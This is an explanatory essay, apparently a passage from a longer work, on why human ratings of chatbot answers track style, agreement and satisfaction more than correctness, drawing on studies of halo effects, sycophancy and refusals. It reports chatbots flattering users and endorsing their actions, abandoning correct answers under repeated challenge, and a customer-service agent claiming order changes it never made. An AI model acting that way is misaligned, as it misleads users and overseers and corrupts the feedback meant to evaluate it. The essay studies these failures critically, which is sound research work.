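A common suggestion is to have a different person rate each attribute, and *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* shows why. The same observers rated people's personality and competence, and all six relationships the researchers expected between the ratings appeared. The researchers concluded that only independent raters for each trait, or an outside measure of performance, could distinguish real relationships from halo.

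Using separate raters changes the correlation in the earlier formula to (1 − h)ρ + hs, where s is the correlation between the two raters' general impressions. If their impressions are unrelated, s is 0 and the illusory part disappears. But the person rating accuracy still has to read the prose, and if its confidence impresses both raters, s is close to 1 and using separate raters makes little difference.

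A simpler version keeps the same raters but changes the order of their work. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, which concerns university admissions, recommends scoring one component of every application before starting on the next. Someone rating 50 chatbot answers could likewise score them all for accuracy, then return to score them for clarity. This makes it harder to copy one rating from another, but the rater has to read everything twice.

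Adding more questions to one form may not be enough. When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy as a separate question, the crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as highly as short correct ones (963). GPT-4's judgments did improve, but it judged each aspect in a separate query, while people judged all three on one form. The study therefore doesn't show whether separating the judgments this way would also help people.

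Discarding judgments that raters say they are unsure of is unlikely to remove many mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of retrieved passages or model-written explanations. They were generally confident when they were right, but their confidence also averaged above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they were wrong.

Checking claims one at a time removes style from the evaluation more directly. A researcher splits an answer into short, plain statements and asks someone to verify each against a reliable source, so the checker doesn't see how confident or clumsy the original wording was. The confident warfarin answer becomes "ibuprofen and warfarin do not interact" and "the usual dose of ibuprofen is safe with warfarin", both false. The hesitant answer becomes "taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding",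 which is true.

Checking each claim in an answer is slow. Counting the share of true claims also treats a wrong dose and a wrong date as equally serious, and it rewards a chatbot for adding trivial facts. It misses omissions too, so an answer about ibuprofen could get a perfect score without mentioning bleeding. Claim-checking therefore works best alongside a rating of the whole answer, which can reflect whether the answer was complete and easy to understand.

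Statistical control for style adjusts the ratings after people have made them. For side-by-side comparisons, a simple model that controls for length is:

log[P(X beats Y) / P(Y beats X)] = (q_X − q_Y) + β(L_X − L_Y)

Here q is a chatbot's general strength, L is the length of its answer in hundreds of words, and β is how much each extra hundred words improves its chances. The model can estimate β because length varies from question to question. If X wins more often on the questions where its answer is unusually long, β is positive. Adding similar terms controls for headings, lists or bold text. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on side-by-side votes, introduced this kind of adjustment in 2024.

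The length coefficient β includes any real benefit of length as well as bias, so adjusting for it can remove both. Suppose X's answers average 100 words more than Y's, and X wins 62% of comparisons, a log-odds advantage of 0.5. If β is 0.4 per 100 words, the adjustment leaves X an advantage of 0.1, or 52.5% of comparisons. But if 0.3 of that 0.4 comes from useful details that Y left out, and only 0.1 from a bias towards long text, removing only the bias would leave X an advantage of 0.4, or about 60%. The full adjustment would therefore remove most of X's real lead. The votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of β is bias.

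An experiment can help separate the effect of length from the effect of useful detail. Researchers could take a set of answers, pad a random half with sentences that add no information, and measure how much the padding raises their chances of winning. Subtracting only that amount would preserve the credit for useful detail. The same method works for tone if researchers check that the confident and cautious versions make the same claims and that the caution isn't warranted. When the facts are uncertain, a cautious answer is more accurate than a confident one, so a correction that treats them as equal would remove a difference the ratings should show.

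## Correctness that the rater cannot check

Even if style had no influence on ratings, many raters would still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an editor rewrote both warfarin answers in the same plain prose, a reader who knows no pharmacology would still not know whether ibuprofen is safe. This differs from a halo effect because the rater lacks the information needed to rate accurately.

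In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay people judged most of the low-accuracy medical answers valid, and style alone does not easily explain why. The accurate AI answers, the inaccurate ones and the doctors' answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading ease. A separate group of lay readers said they understood the inaccurate AI answers (4.56 out of 5) as well as the accurate ones (4.53), so how well they understood an answer did not indicate whether it was right. The researchers did not measure how confident the answers sounded, so a confident tone may have played some part.

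### What it would take to check an answer

Raters could check some answers themselves if they made the effort. *GAUGE*, a study from Amazon (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), describes a chatbot tutoring someone in mathematics. The problem was how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The chatbot correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165, although 11 times 30 is 330. The person rated the conversation 10 out of 10.

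Raters can also check the answer to the basic warfarin question, because the leaflet in a packet of ibuprofen warns about blood thinners. But many people rely on trust rather than spend minutes checking an answer they can rate in seconds. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was wrong, and some seemed to agree with it regardless.

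Other answers need an expert to check them. A patient with several illnesses who asks a chatbot which of ten medicines to stop can read every leaflet and still not know whether the answer is right, because the leaflets don't explain how to weigh one risk against another.

Even an expert sometimes has to wait to find out whether an answer was correct. Nobody can be sure today whether a suggested roof repair will hold through the winter. A customer may learn only when the parcel arrives that a chatbot never changed the order.

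### How much a thumbs-up reveals

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rated answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up | 720 | 170 | 890 | 81% |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 30 | 110 | 73% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

A thumbs-up raises the chance that an answer is correct only from 80% to 81%. A thumbs-down is more informative, but most answers that receive one are still correct.

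The same result follows from multiplying odds:

odds of being correct after a thumbs-up = odds before × (approval of correct answers / approval of wrong answers)

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones. A thumbs-up then raises the odds that an answer is correct from 4 to 4 × 0.90/0.85, or about 4.2, which is a probability of 81%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two approval rates, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of correctness. If raters approved only 45% of wrong answers, the ratio would be 2 and a thumbs-up would raise the probability to 89%.

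Shekar and colleagues measured lay raters' approval rates of 95% for high-accuracy AI answers and 87% for low-accuracy ones. The ratio is roughly 1.09, close to the one in this example. If 80% of answers were correct, approval from those raters would again raise the chance that an answer is correct to 81%.

A low ratio also makes it hard to detect improvement. If the chatbot's accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, its approval would rise from 89% to 89.5%. Detecting that change would take about 60,000 ratings of each version, by the sample-size formula used earlier for ceiling effects. If someone could check the answers, about 200 answers from each version would be enough. Even with 60,000 ratings, a small change in style between the two versions could easily hide the improvement or exaggerate it.

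### Whether ratings carry any information about correctness

Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that ratings by non-experts say nothing about correctness. The argument has two premises:

1. A rating reflects what the rater perceives.
2. The rater cannot perceive whether the answer is correct.
3. Therefore, the rating carries no information about correctness.

The first premise describes a thumbs rating given seconds after reading well, but what a rater perceives can change. A programmer who runs the suggested code and sees it crash may return to click thumbs-down. The argument therefore applies best to ratings given before the answer has had any consequences.

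The second premise is often false because raters have partial knowledge. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans rated answers to everyday questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true answer and a false one for each question, and each participant saw at most one of the two. On a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate), true answers averaged between 3.86 and 3.98, depending on the group, and false answers between 3.05 and 3.16. Participants were far from certain but did better than guessing. The gap between ratings of true and false answers was smaller among people who strongly dislike uncertainty.

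A rater who can't judge directly whether an answer is correct may still notice that it contradicts itself, or that its working doesn't match its conclusion. Such cues are not always there, because an assertive style can hide errors and training the chatbot can make them harder to spot.

Pooling many ratings might also extract information that a single rating barely contains. Suppose 1,000 people independently rate the same answer, with the approval rates from the example. A correct answer gets about 900 thumbs-up and a wrong one about 850, and chance typically shifts each count by about 10. A cutoff at 875 would classify about 99% of answers correctly.

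But raters are not independent if they share the same misconceptions. Suppose instead that each answer convinces either everyone or no one, and that 90% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones convince everyone. The average approval rates are the same as before, but every rating of an answer after the first repeats it and adds no information. An answer with 1,000 thumbs-up is still only 81% likely to be correct. Real ratings fall between these extremes. Pooling ratings should work better for mistakes that some people catch than for popular myths.

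The argument therefore fails as a general claim, but a weaker version is true. Ratings are informative about correctness only to the extent that raters can judge it from their own knowledge and cues in the answer, and sometimes they can hardly judge it at all.

### Satisfactory conversations that failed

In *GAUGE*, ratings contained almost no information about success. Bodhwani and colleagues tested customer-service chatbots that can look up and change orders or bookings. A language model played the customers, and mostly automatic checks determined whether each chatbot had completed its task. Three lay people then read 150 of the conversations and rated them from 1 to 7, without knowing the outcomes or which chatbot they were rating.

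Raters gave 40 of the 150 conversations a satisfaction score of 5 or more, and 23 of those 40 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate among all 150 was 57.3%, so the conversations rated satisfactory were no more likely to have succeeded. Across all 150, the scores separated successes from failures no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.44, where guessing gives 0.5). With only 40 satisfied ratings, the true failure rate among such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%, so a modest relationship remains possible, but the results show no sign of one.

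In one failed conversation, a customer asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders. The agent reported making both changes but left one order as it was. The mistake was in the store's database, which the raters couldn't see, and they gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

The raters also scored respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether they would use the service again, but none of these scores predicted success. Of the conversations rated 5 or more for helpfulness, 63% had failed. Pooling the ratings didn't help much either, at least with three raters. Taking each rater separately, 58%, 60% and 64% of the conversations that satisfied them had failed.

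The study also reports failure rates for satisfactory conversations in three areas:

| Area | Who rated the conversations | Share of satisfactory conversations that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | A language model playing a customer | 24.1% |
| Airline | A language model playing a customer | 62.1% |
| Mathematics tutoring | People | 38.7% (12 of 31) |

These percentages are hard to interpret without the failure rate among all conversations in each area. If 62% of all airline conversations failed, satisfaction was uninformative there, but if 90% failed, it was very informative. The result from the 150 conversations is useful because it can be compared with the overall rate.

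The researchers also made some agents worse on purpose. One version had to stop after six steps, too few to complete any of its tasks. Its average satisfaction score was still 4.64 out of 7, higher than the 4.15 for the standard version, which completed 67% of its tasks. The raters did notice other kinds of damage, since three agents with severely limited output length scored between 2.69 and 3.12. Each version had only about a dozen rated conversations, so these averages are rough.

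More evidence seems to improve such judgments. In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% failed. Among the conversations approved by a model judge that saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, 20% had failed. Among those approved by another model that saw only what a customer would see, 32.7% had failed. The first judge was also told to consider whether the agent completed the task, so access to evidence may not explain the whole difference.

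The study has two limits as evidence about real ratings. The customers were simulated, and the raters read conversations about orders that weren't theirs. A real customer knows what they wanted and may check their account before rating. Raters were also told to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent could feel great without solving the problem. This encouraged them to separate satisfaction from success. Their ratings may have been a good measure of how the service felt, and people asked whether the task had succeeded might have judged that more accurately.

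### False answers and refusals

Ignorance is not the only reason wrong answers get good ratings. Nahar and colleagues also asked how satisfied people were with each response, and included some in which the chatbot said it was unable to answer. Four groups saw either two or four refusals among 18 responses, with or without a reason, such as conflicting information. A fifth group saw none. These are the averages on five-point scales, with ranges across the groups:

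| Response | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | 3.75 to 3.78 | 3.86 to 3.98 |
| False answer | 2.97 to 3.09 | 3.05 to 3.16 |
| Refusal with a reason, two of 18 | 1.91 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, four of 18 | 1.41 | not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.23 to 1.24 | not asked |

People preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. A chatbot that doesn't know the answer would therefore get higher ratings by guessing. Even if every guess were wrong, its ratings would average about 3, compared with 1.91 for the highest-rated refusals.

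People who preferred false answers may not have known they were false. An accuracy rating of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many people probably thought a false answer might be right. If so, it had some chance of giving them useful information, unlike a refusal. People could also reasonably be dissatisfied with any response that left the question open. The ratings may have measured satisfaction well, but they would be a poor guide to whether the chatbot should have answered.

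People penalized refusals when they rated single responses but not when they rated the system. After all 18 responses, people scored the chatbot on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These scores did not differ significantly between the groups that saw refusals and the group that saw none. A company that looked only at thumbs ratings could therefore overestimate how much occasional refusals damage users' opinion of its chatbot.

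The participants had not asked the questions themselves and had nothing at stake. People would also expect a chatbot to answer many of the questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink. Someone who asks about a dangerous dose and cares more about avoiding a mistake might rate refusals higher.

### What experts catch and miss

Experts can recognise errors that the wording of an answer doesn't reveal. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, collected 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions about primary care. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer marked it as problematic if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write.

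| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe | Average score out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | not listed | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3 | 43.2% | 13.1% | 3.38 |

The answers date from late 2024, so these rates don't describe current chatbots. But the chatbots ranked in the same order by average score as by share of problematic answers, which shows that a short scale can reflect correctness when the rater has the necessary knowledge. This agreement is partly expected, because the same physician made both judgments.

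Many of the faults the physicians caught were omissions. The most common was failing to ask about the patient's circumstances, and depending on the chatbot, 18% to 22% of answers lacked a critical fact or piece of advice. When a parent asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o gave a calm list of steps but didn't check that the object was a penny and not a button battery, which would need urgent removal. To notice such an omission, a reader has to know what a complete answer would contain. Poor writing was the rarest fault, so readers had little sign from the prose that an answer was flawed.

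Some errors were dangerous only for certain people. Asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested giving a baby water, which can be fatal for infants under six months. A parent of a four-year-old could follow similar advice without harm and rate it highly. The study had no lay raters, so it can't show how many of these errors ordinary users would have noticed.

The study also can't show what the physicians missed. Only one physician judged the answers to each question, so no one else could catch an oversight or disagree. Experts can also be unsure. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, an answer could count as highly accurate even if two of the four physicians had marked it "maybe". A physician can object that an answer about heartburn is too reassuring, but can't tell from the text whether the person asking is having a heart attack.

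Experts can be worth their cost. In the earlier example, about 200 expert checks of each version would replace 60,000 lay ratings, assuming the experts make few mistakes.

A company could also try to combine the two kinds of rating. It could have experts check a sample of answers, use the sample to estimate how often users approve correct and wrong ones, and then calculate accuracy from users' overall approval:

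accuracy = (overall approval − approval of wrong answers) / (approval of correct answers − approval of wrong answers)

In the example, this gives (0.89 − 0.85) / (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.8, which is the true accuracy. But dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the approval rate by 20, so a measured approval rate of 90% instead of 89% would give an accuracy of 100%. The calculation is useful only if users can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

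### Sources and tools for checking

Citations can let a lay reader check an answer that otherwise only an expert could check. They help only if the cited sources support the answer and people read them. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) studied answer engines, which search the web and write a summary with citations. They had 21 people who had a PhD or were studying for one ask the engines questions from their own fields and on debate topics. All 21 noticed citations that misattributed or misinterpreted their sources. In one case, the statement was true but the cited page didn't contain it.

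Fourteen participants complained that checking was extra work. One admitted to seeing that there was a source but not verifying it. The researchers had encouraged participants to open links, so people probably check less in ordinary use. The study tested systems from 2024, and newer ones may cite more accurately, but reading the sources still takes time.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with sources, and some with a label or percentage for the chatbot's confidence. These indicators had a small effect on people's perceptions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

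Confidence indicators are also easy to misunderstand. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some thought a percentage meant the probability that the answer was correct, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to. An indicator meant to encourage checking could therefore lead some users to check less.

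To make ratings more accurate, an indicator has to widen the gap between how much raters approve of correct answers and how much they approve of wrong ones. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues review, highlighting the uncertain parts of answers made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. In another study, people who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the chatbot but still sometimes relied on it too much.

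Software can check some outcomes without asking anyone, for example by running code or looking up an order in a database. The easiest checks may miss most failures. Bodhwani and colleagues found that testing whether a conversation had finished caught every conversation that broke off early. But 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations in their larger set ended normally, so detecting those failures required checking what the agent had done.

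### A "cannot judge" option

A form with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons records guesses and informed judgments the same way. A "cannot judge" button would let raters separate the two, and the share who click it would also be useful information.

The button's value depends on whether raters know what they don't know. The approval rates in the earlier example, 90% for correct answers and 85% for wrong ones, could arise if 5% of raters always recognised the right verdict and the other 95% approved about 89% of everything. The table shows what would happen if some of the uninformed raters clicked "cannot judge":

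| Uninformed raters who click "cannot judge" | Chance that an answer with a thumbs-up is correct |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81% |
| Half | 82% |
| 90% | 86% |
| All | 100% |

A thumbs-up would be reliable only if almost all the uninformed raters recognised their ignorance, and people are not always good at this. When Shekar and colleagues asked lay people whether a doctor or an AI had written each medical answer, they were right only 50% to 53% of the time. Yet their confidence averaged close to 4 out of 5 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong. Judging who wrote an answer is different from judging whether it is correct, but if raters were as overconfident about correctness, a "cannot judge" button would be much less useful.

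Tired raters might also click the "cannot judge" button to finish sooner. The remaining ratings would come mostly from easy questions, so an average that left out the "cannot judge" responses would be a poor measure of performance on difficult ones. Reporting the share of these responses beside the approval rate for each subject would help. For example, a chatbot's 90% approval on tax questions looks less impressive if 70% of raters said they couldn't judge its answers.

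### Ratings after the outcome

A delayed rating is collected after the user has had a chance to find out whether the answer was correct. For example, a chatbot that gave advice about a leaking roof could ask after the next heavy rain whether the repair had worked, instead of asking whether the advice was helpful. Warren and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by collecting people's perceptions before and after telling them whether the answer was correct. The indicators' effect disappeared once people had been told, which suggests that a later rating can reduce the influence of how the chatbot presented the answer. Outside an experiment, however, users rarely find out so clearly whether an answer was correct.

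Luck can make outcomes a misleading guide to whether an answer was correct. Suppose, for illustration, that taking ibuprofen with warfarin caused serious bleeding in one patient in 100. The other 99 might report that their headache went away and give a thumbs-up to an answer that wrongly called the combination safe. Conversely, advice to go to hospital with chest pain may look like a mistake if the cause turns out to be heartburn, although it was right given what anyone knew at the time.

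Missing responses would probably be an even greater problem with delayed ratings than with immediate ones. Users may have forgotten the answer, and those who suffered the worst harm may never return to report it. Draelos and colleagues think dangerous answers could go underreported because nobody is likely to search the chat history of a patient who has just come to serious harm.

Delayed ratings work best when the result is quick, clear and closely tied to the answer, as with code, bookings and recipes. Immediate ratings are better for judging whether an explanation was easy to follow. Asking the same users at both times would show how often they approve an answer that later fails.

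## Higher ratings for answers that agree with the rater

Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by whether it fits what they already think. Agreement bias is a tendency to rate an answer higher because it supports the rater's view, conduct or work, when a less supportive answer would be just as accurate. Suppose one chatbot tells a short-story writer that the dialogue is lively, another says the opening is slow, and both are right. A writer who rates the first comment as more accurate shows agreement bias.

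Agreement bias is a response to the answer, whereas acquiescence is a response to the wording of the rating form. Agreement bias also differs from a halo effect, which usually starts from a trait that every reader can see, such as fluency. Agreement depends on the reader as well as the text, because an answer that supports one rater's view can contradict another's.

Whether this bias cancels out in the average depends on how many raters agree with the answer. Suppose agreement adds a quarter of a point to a rating and disagreement subtracts a quarter. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer and half the raters agree with it, the average is unaffected. If 80% of raters believe a myth, an answer that repeats the myth gains 0.15 points on average and a correct answer loses 0.15. A sycophantic chatbot that tells each rater what that rater already believes gains the full quarter-point whatever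 the mix of raters.

### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

It can be reasonable for raters to prefer answers that match their own knowledge, because agreement can be evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose a rater and a chatbot each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, the answer is correct 94% of the time (64/68). When they disagree, the chatbot is right only half the time.

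A chatbot's agreement is no evidence that the rater is right if the chatbot copies the rater's opinion. If the rater is right 80% of the time, the chatbot will be too. A rater who doesn't notice the copying will mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

Using topics without a settled answer can reduce the role of reasonable inference. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss questions such as whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers recorded each person's opinion, then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against.

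People were more satisfied with a chatbot that argued for their own view. Support for the proposal correlated with satisfaction at 0.22 when the chatbot argued for the proposal and at −0.14 when it argued against it. The correlations with trust were 0.29 and −0.24. These effects are modest and barely show in the overall averages, where satisfaction was 3.43 out of 5 with the chatbots in favour and 3.54 with those against.

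People also rated chatbots that shared their opinion as warmer, which is hard to explain by saying they thought those chatbots were right. However, the conversations were live, so they may really have been friendlier when the person and the chatbot agreed.

Ratings of persuasiveness were a poor guide to which conversations changed people's minds. People rated the chatbot on their own side as more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking to one on the other side. Some of that movement may not be persuasion, because people who first report a strong opinion often give a milder one when asked again.

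### Advice about personal conflicts

Agreement can also mean approving of what someone did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*) that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to see how people respond to such endorsement.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or sided with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real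 conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

These are the estimated effects of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one, on scales with a maximum of 7:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
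| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The study found a similar pattern in participants' behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

In the imagined conflicts, participants rated the approving reply higher although it contradicted the forum's verdict. If that verdict is the standard, they gave the worse reply the higher rating. The real conflicts had no such standard. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report telling the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had probably behaved well and had good reason to rate that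 chatbot low.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap in quality ratings could therefore mean that people rated approving answers higher than they would have rated neutral ones, rated condemning answers lower, or both. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether approval made people less willing to apologise than they would have been without advice.

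Many participants didn't recognise the approval as one-sided, and described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found the same in political conversations. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, explains that in the third experiment some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. People's enjoyment came from the validation, while one-sided facts made their opinions more extreme. A rating of enjoyment would therefore not measure the facts' effect on people's opinions.

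### Accuracy-first and sycophantic chatbots

If people reward agreement, a chatbot that agrees more should get higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and another had no special instructions. A mildly sycophantic version validated users but could gently raise concerns, and a strongly sycophantic version was instructed never to say that the user was wrong.

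In one study, 200 people each discussed three policies with one of these chatbots: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the unmodified one. Trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. The researchers also tested the chatbots without participants, and the table sets those results beside the satisfaction ratings, adjusted for differences between participants:

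| Version | Validated users seeking advice or sharing views | Correct after repeated challenges | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy-first | 50% | 82% | – |
| Unmodified | 78% | 60% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.52 |

Satisfaction rises from the first row to the second, but not after that. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified model on satisfaction, trust or respect. These results don't fit the idea that people always want more flattery.

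The results also don't show that people knowingly chose wrong answers. The accuracy scores come from factual questions on which a simulated user kept insisting on a false answer, while participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree. On ordinary knowledge questions without pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%.

In a separate study, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with a chatbot's feedback. Those given the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those given the mildly sycophantic one. But when a language model graded the final emails from 0 to 5, quality did not differ significantly between the four groups. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The satisfaction ratings came from the policy discussions, so the two studies can't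 show whether people were happier with less useful feedback.

### Why more flattery did not raise ratings

The sycophantic versions may not have scored higher because the unmodified model already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement. This ceiling effect can't explain why both versions scored slightly lower than the unmodified model, but the differences, 0.12 and 0.17 points, are small enough to be chance. With about 50 people per version, the study may also have been too small to detect a slight gain.

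The unmodified model was also fairly sycophantic. On three sets of opinion questions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they liked a piece of work, it became more positive about as often as the sycophantic versions did. The extra instructions may therefore have made little difference that participants could notice in a short chat about plastics. This seems the most likely reason for the plateau, and it would apply even if the scale left ample room for higher ratings.

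Bluntness could explain the low ratings of the accuracy-first version, which had instructions to be respectful but also to "push back directly", skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies short. The largest gap between it and the other versions was in respect, which suggests that tone played a part. But participants rated whether the chatbot had treated "my viewpoint respectfully", and some people may feel that disagreement is itself disrespectful. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effects of tone and disagreement. Bluntness can't explain the plateau, though, because the sycophantic versions had instructions to be warm.

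People may also have noticed the flattery and disliked it. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, in a complimentary or a neutral tone. These are the average ratings of its authenticity, out of 7:

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Stayed balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
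| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found chatbots that agreed with them more authentic than balanced ones when the tone was neutral, but less authentic when the agreement came with praise. The evidence for this reversal is not strong (p = 0.033), and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones 4.81. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, similarly reports that people viewed chatbots positively if they seemed excited about their ideas, but not if they seemed obsequious.

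People detect flattery more easily when they want a fact. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people to guess the answers to questions such as the month of Napoleon's death, then gave them either ordinary ChatGPT or a version designed to agree with them. Of those given ordinary ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 58% of those given the agreeable version. Reported trust in the agreeable version fell significantly only among people who had learned the correct answers, so its errors may have mattered more than its agreement. Yet of the 16 people who followed it throughout without seeing the correct answers, 15 called it unreliable or inaccurate, and most of those 15 attributed this to its tendency to agree.

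Someone who asks when an event happened wants information they don't have, so an answer that repeats their own guess is obviously useless. In a discussion of gun control or a family quarrel, an answer that agrees with them can look like good judgment. The idea that raters noticed the flattery is therefore a weaker explanation for the plateau in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions than it would be for a quiz.

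The results so far are better explained by raters penalizing disagreement than by raters giving ever higher ratings for more agreement. Consistent with this, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that replies that invalidated the user lowered ratings of likability and trust, but prompting chatbots to behave like companions did not raise them.

### Disagreement without rudeness

An experiment to separate the effects of disagreement and rudeness on ratings would vary each independently. Suppose participants say whether they think ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and then all read a reply saying that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. For those who thought it was safe, a gentle reply might begin "Many people assume it's fine, but" and a blunt one "You're wrong". For those who already knew of the danger, the openings might be "You're right to be careful" and "Correct". Using many questions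 would let each participant be right on some and wrong on others, which would avoid comparing well-informed people with badly informed ones.

The facts would be the same in all four versions, so differences in accuracy couldn't explain the ratings. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Gentle | Blunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the rater | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Disagrees with the rater | 4.2 | 3.7 |

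Comparing only the gentle agreement with the blunt disagreement would show a gap of 0.7 points, close to the one between Naveed and Fain's unmodified and accuracy-first versions. But among gentle replies, disagreement would lower the rating by only 0.2 points, so a developer could close most of the gap by making the tone gentler. If gentle disagreement scored 3.8 instead, a gentler tone would help much less.

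Researchers would also need to check the tone, ideally by asking people with no opinion on the question to rate each reply's politeness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave their agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and formatting. This controls for tone only partly, since a chatbot may still sound sharper when it argues.

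Evidence suggests that rudeness does not fully explain why people give lower ratings to answers that disagree with them. Eder and colleagues gave agreeing and disagreeing chatbots the same style instructions, and participants still preferred the ones that agreed with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, a warm style did not significantly change ratings of quality. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and its use of personal information, and found that warmth made no significant difference to trust. None of these experiments compared tactful and blunt versions of the same correction, so how much tact would help is unknown.

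### Users' perceptions and the value of support

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, argue that research on sycophancy has neglected the people whom models may be flattering. None of the measures they reviewed recorded how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. They recommend that researchers who measure only a model's output replace "sycophancy" with a term such as "agreeableness bias".

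Experiments on users' reactions have since filled part of this gap, but most record whether people liked a chatbot, not whether they noticed it was flattering them. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) still describes measurement from the user's perspective as incomplete, and proposes grading how far a reply validates the user instead of treating sycophancy as present or absent. Whether users notice the flattery matters for interpreting their ratings, because someone who knowingly enjoys encouragement has a different problem, if any, from someone who mistakes it for an independent assessment.

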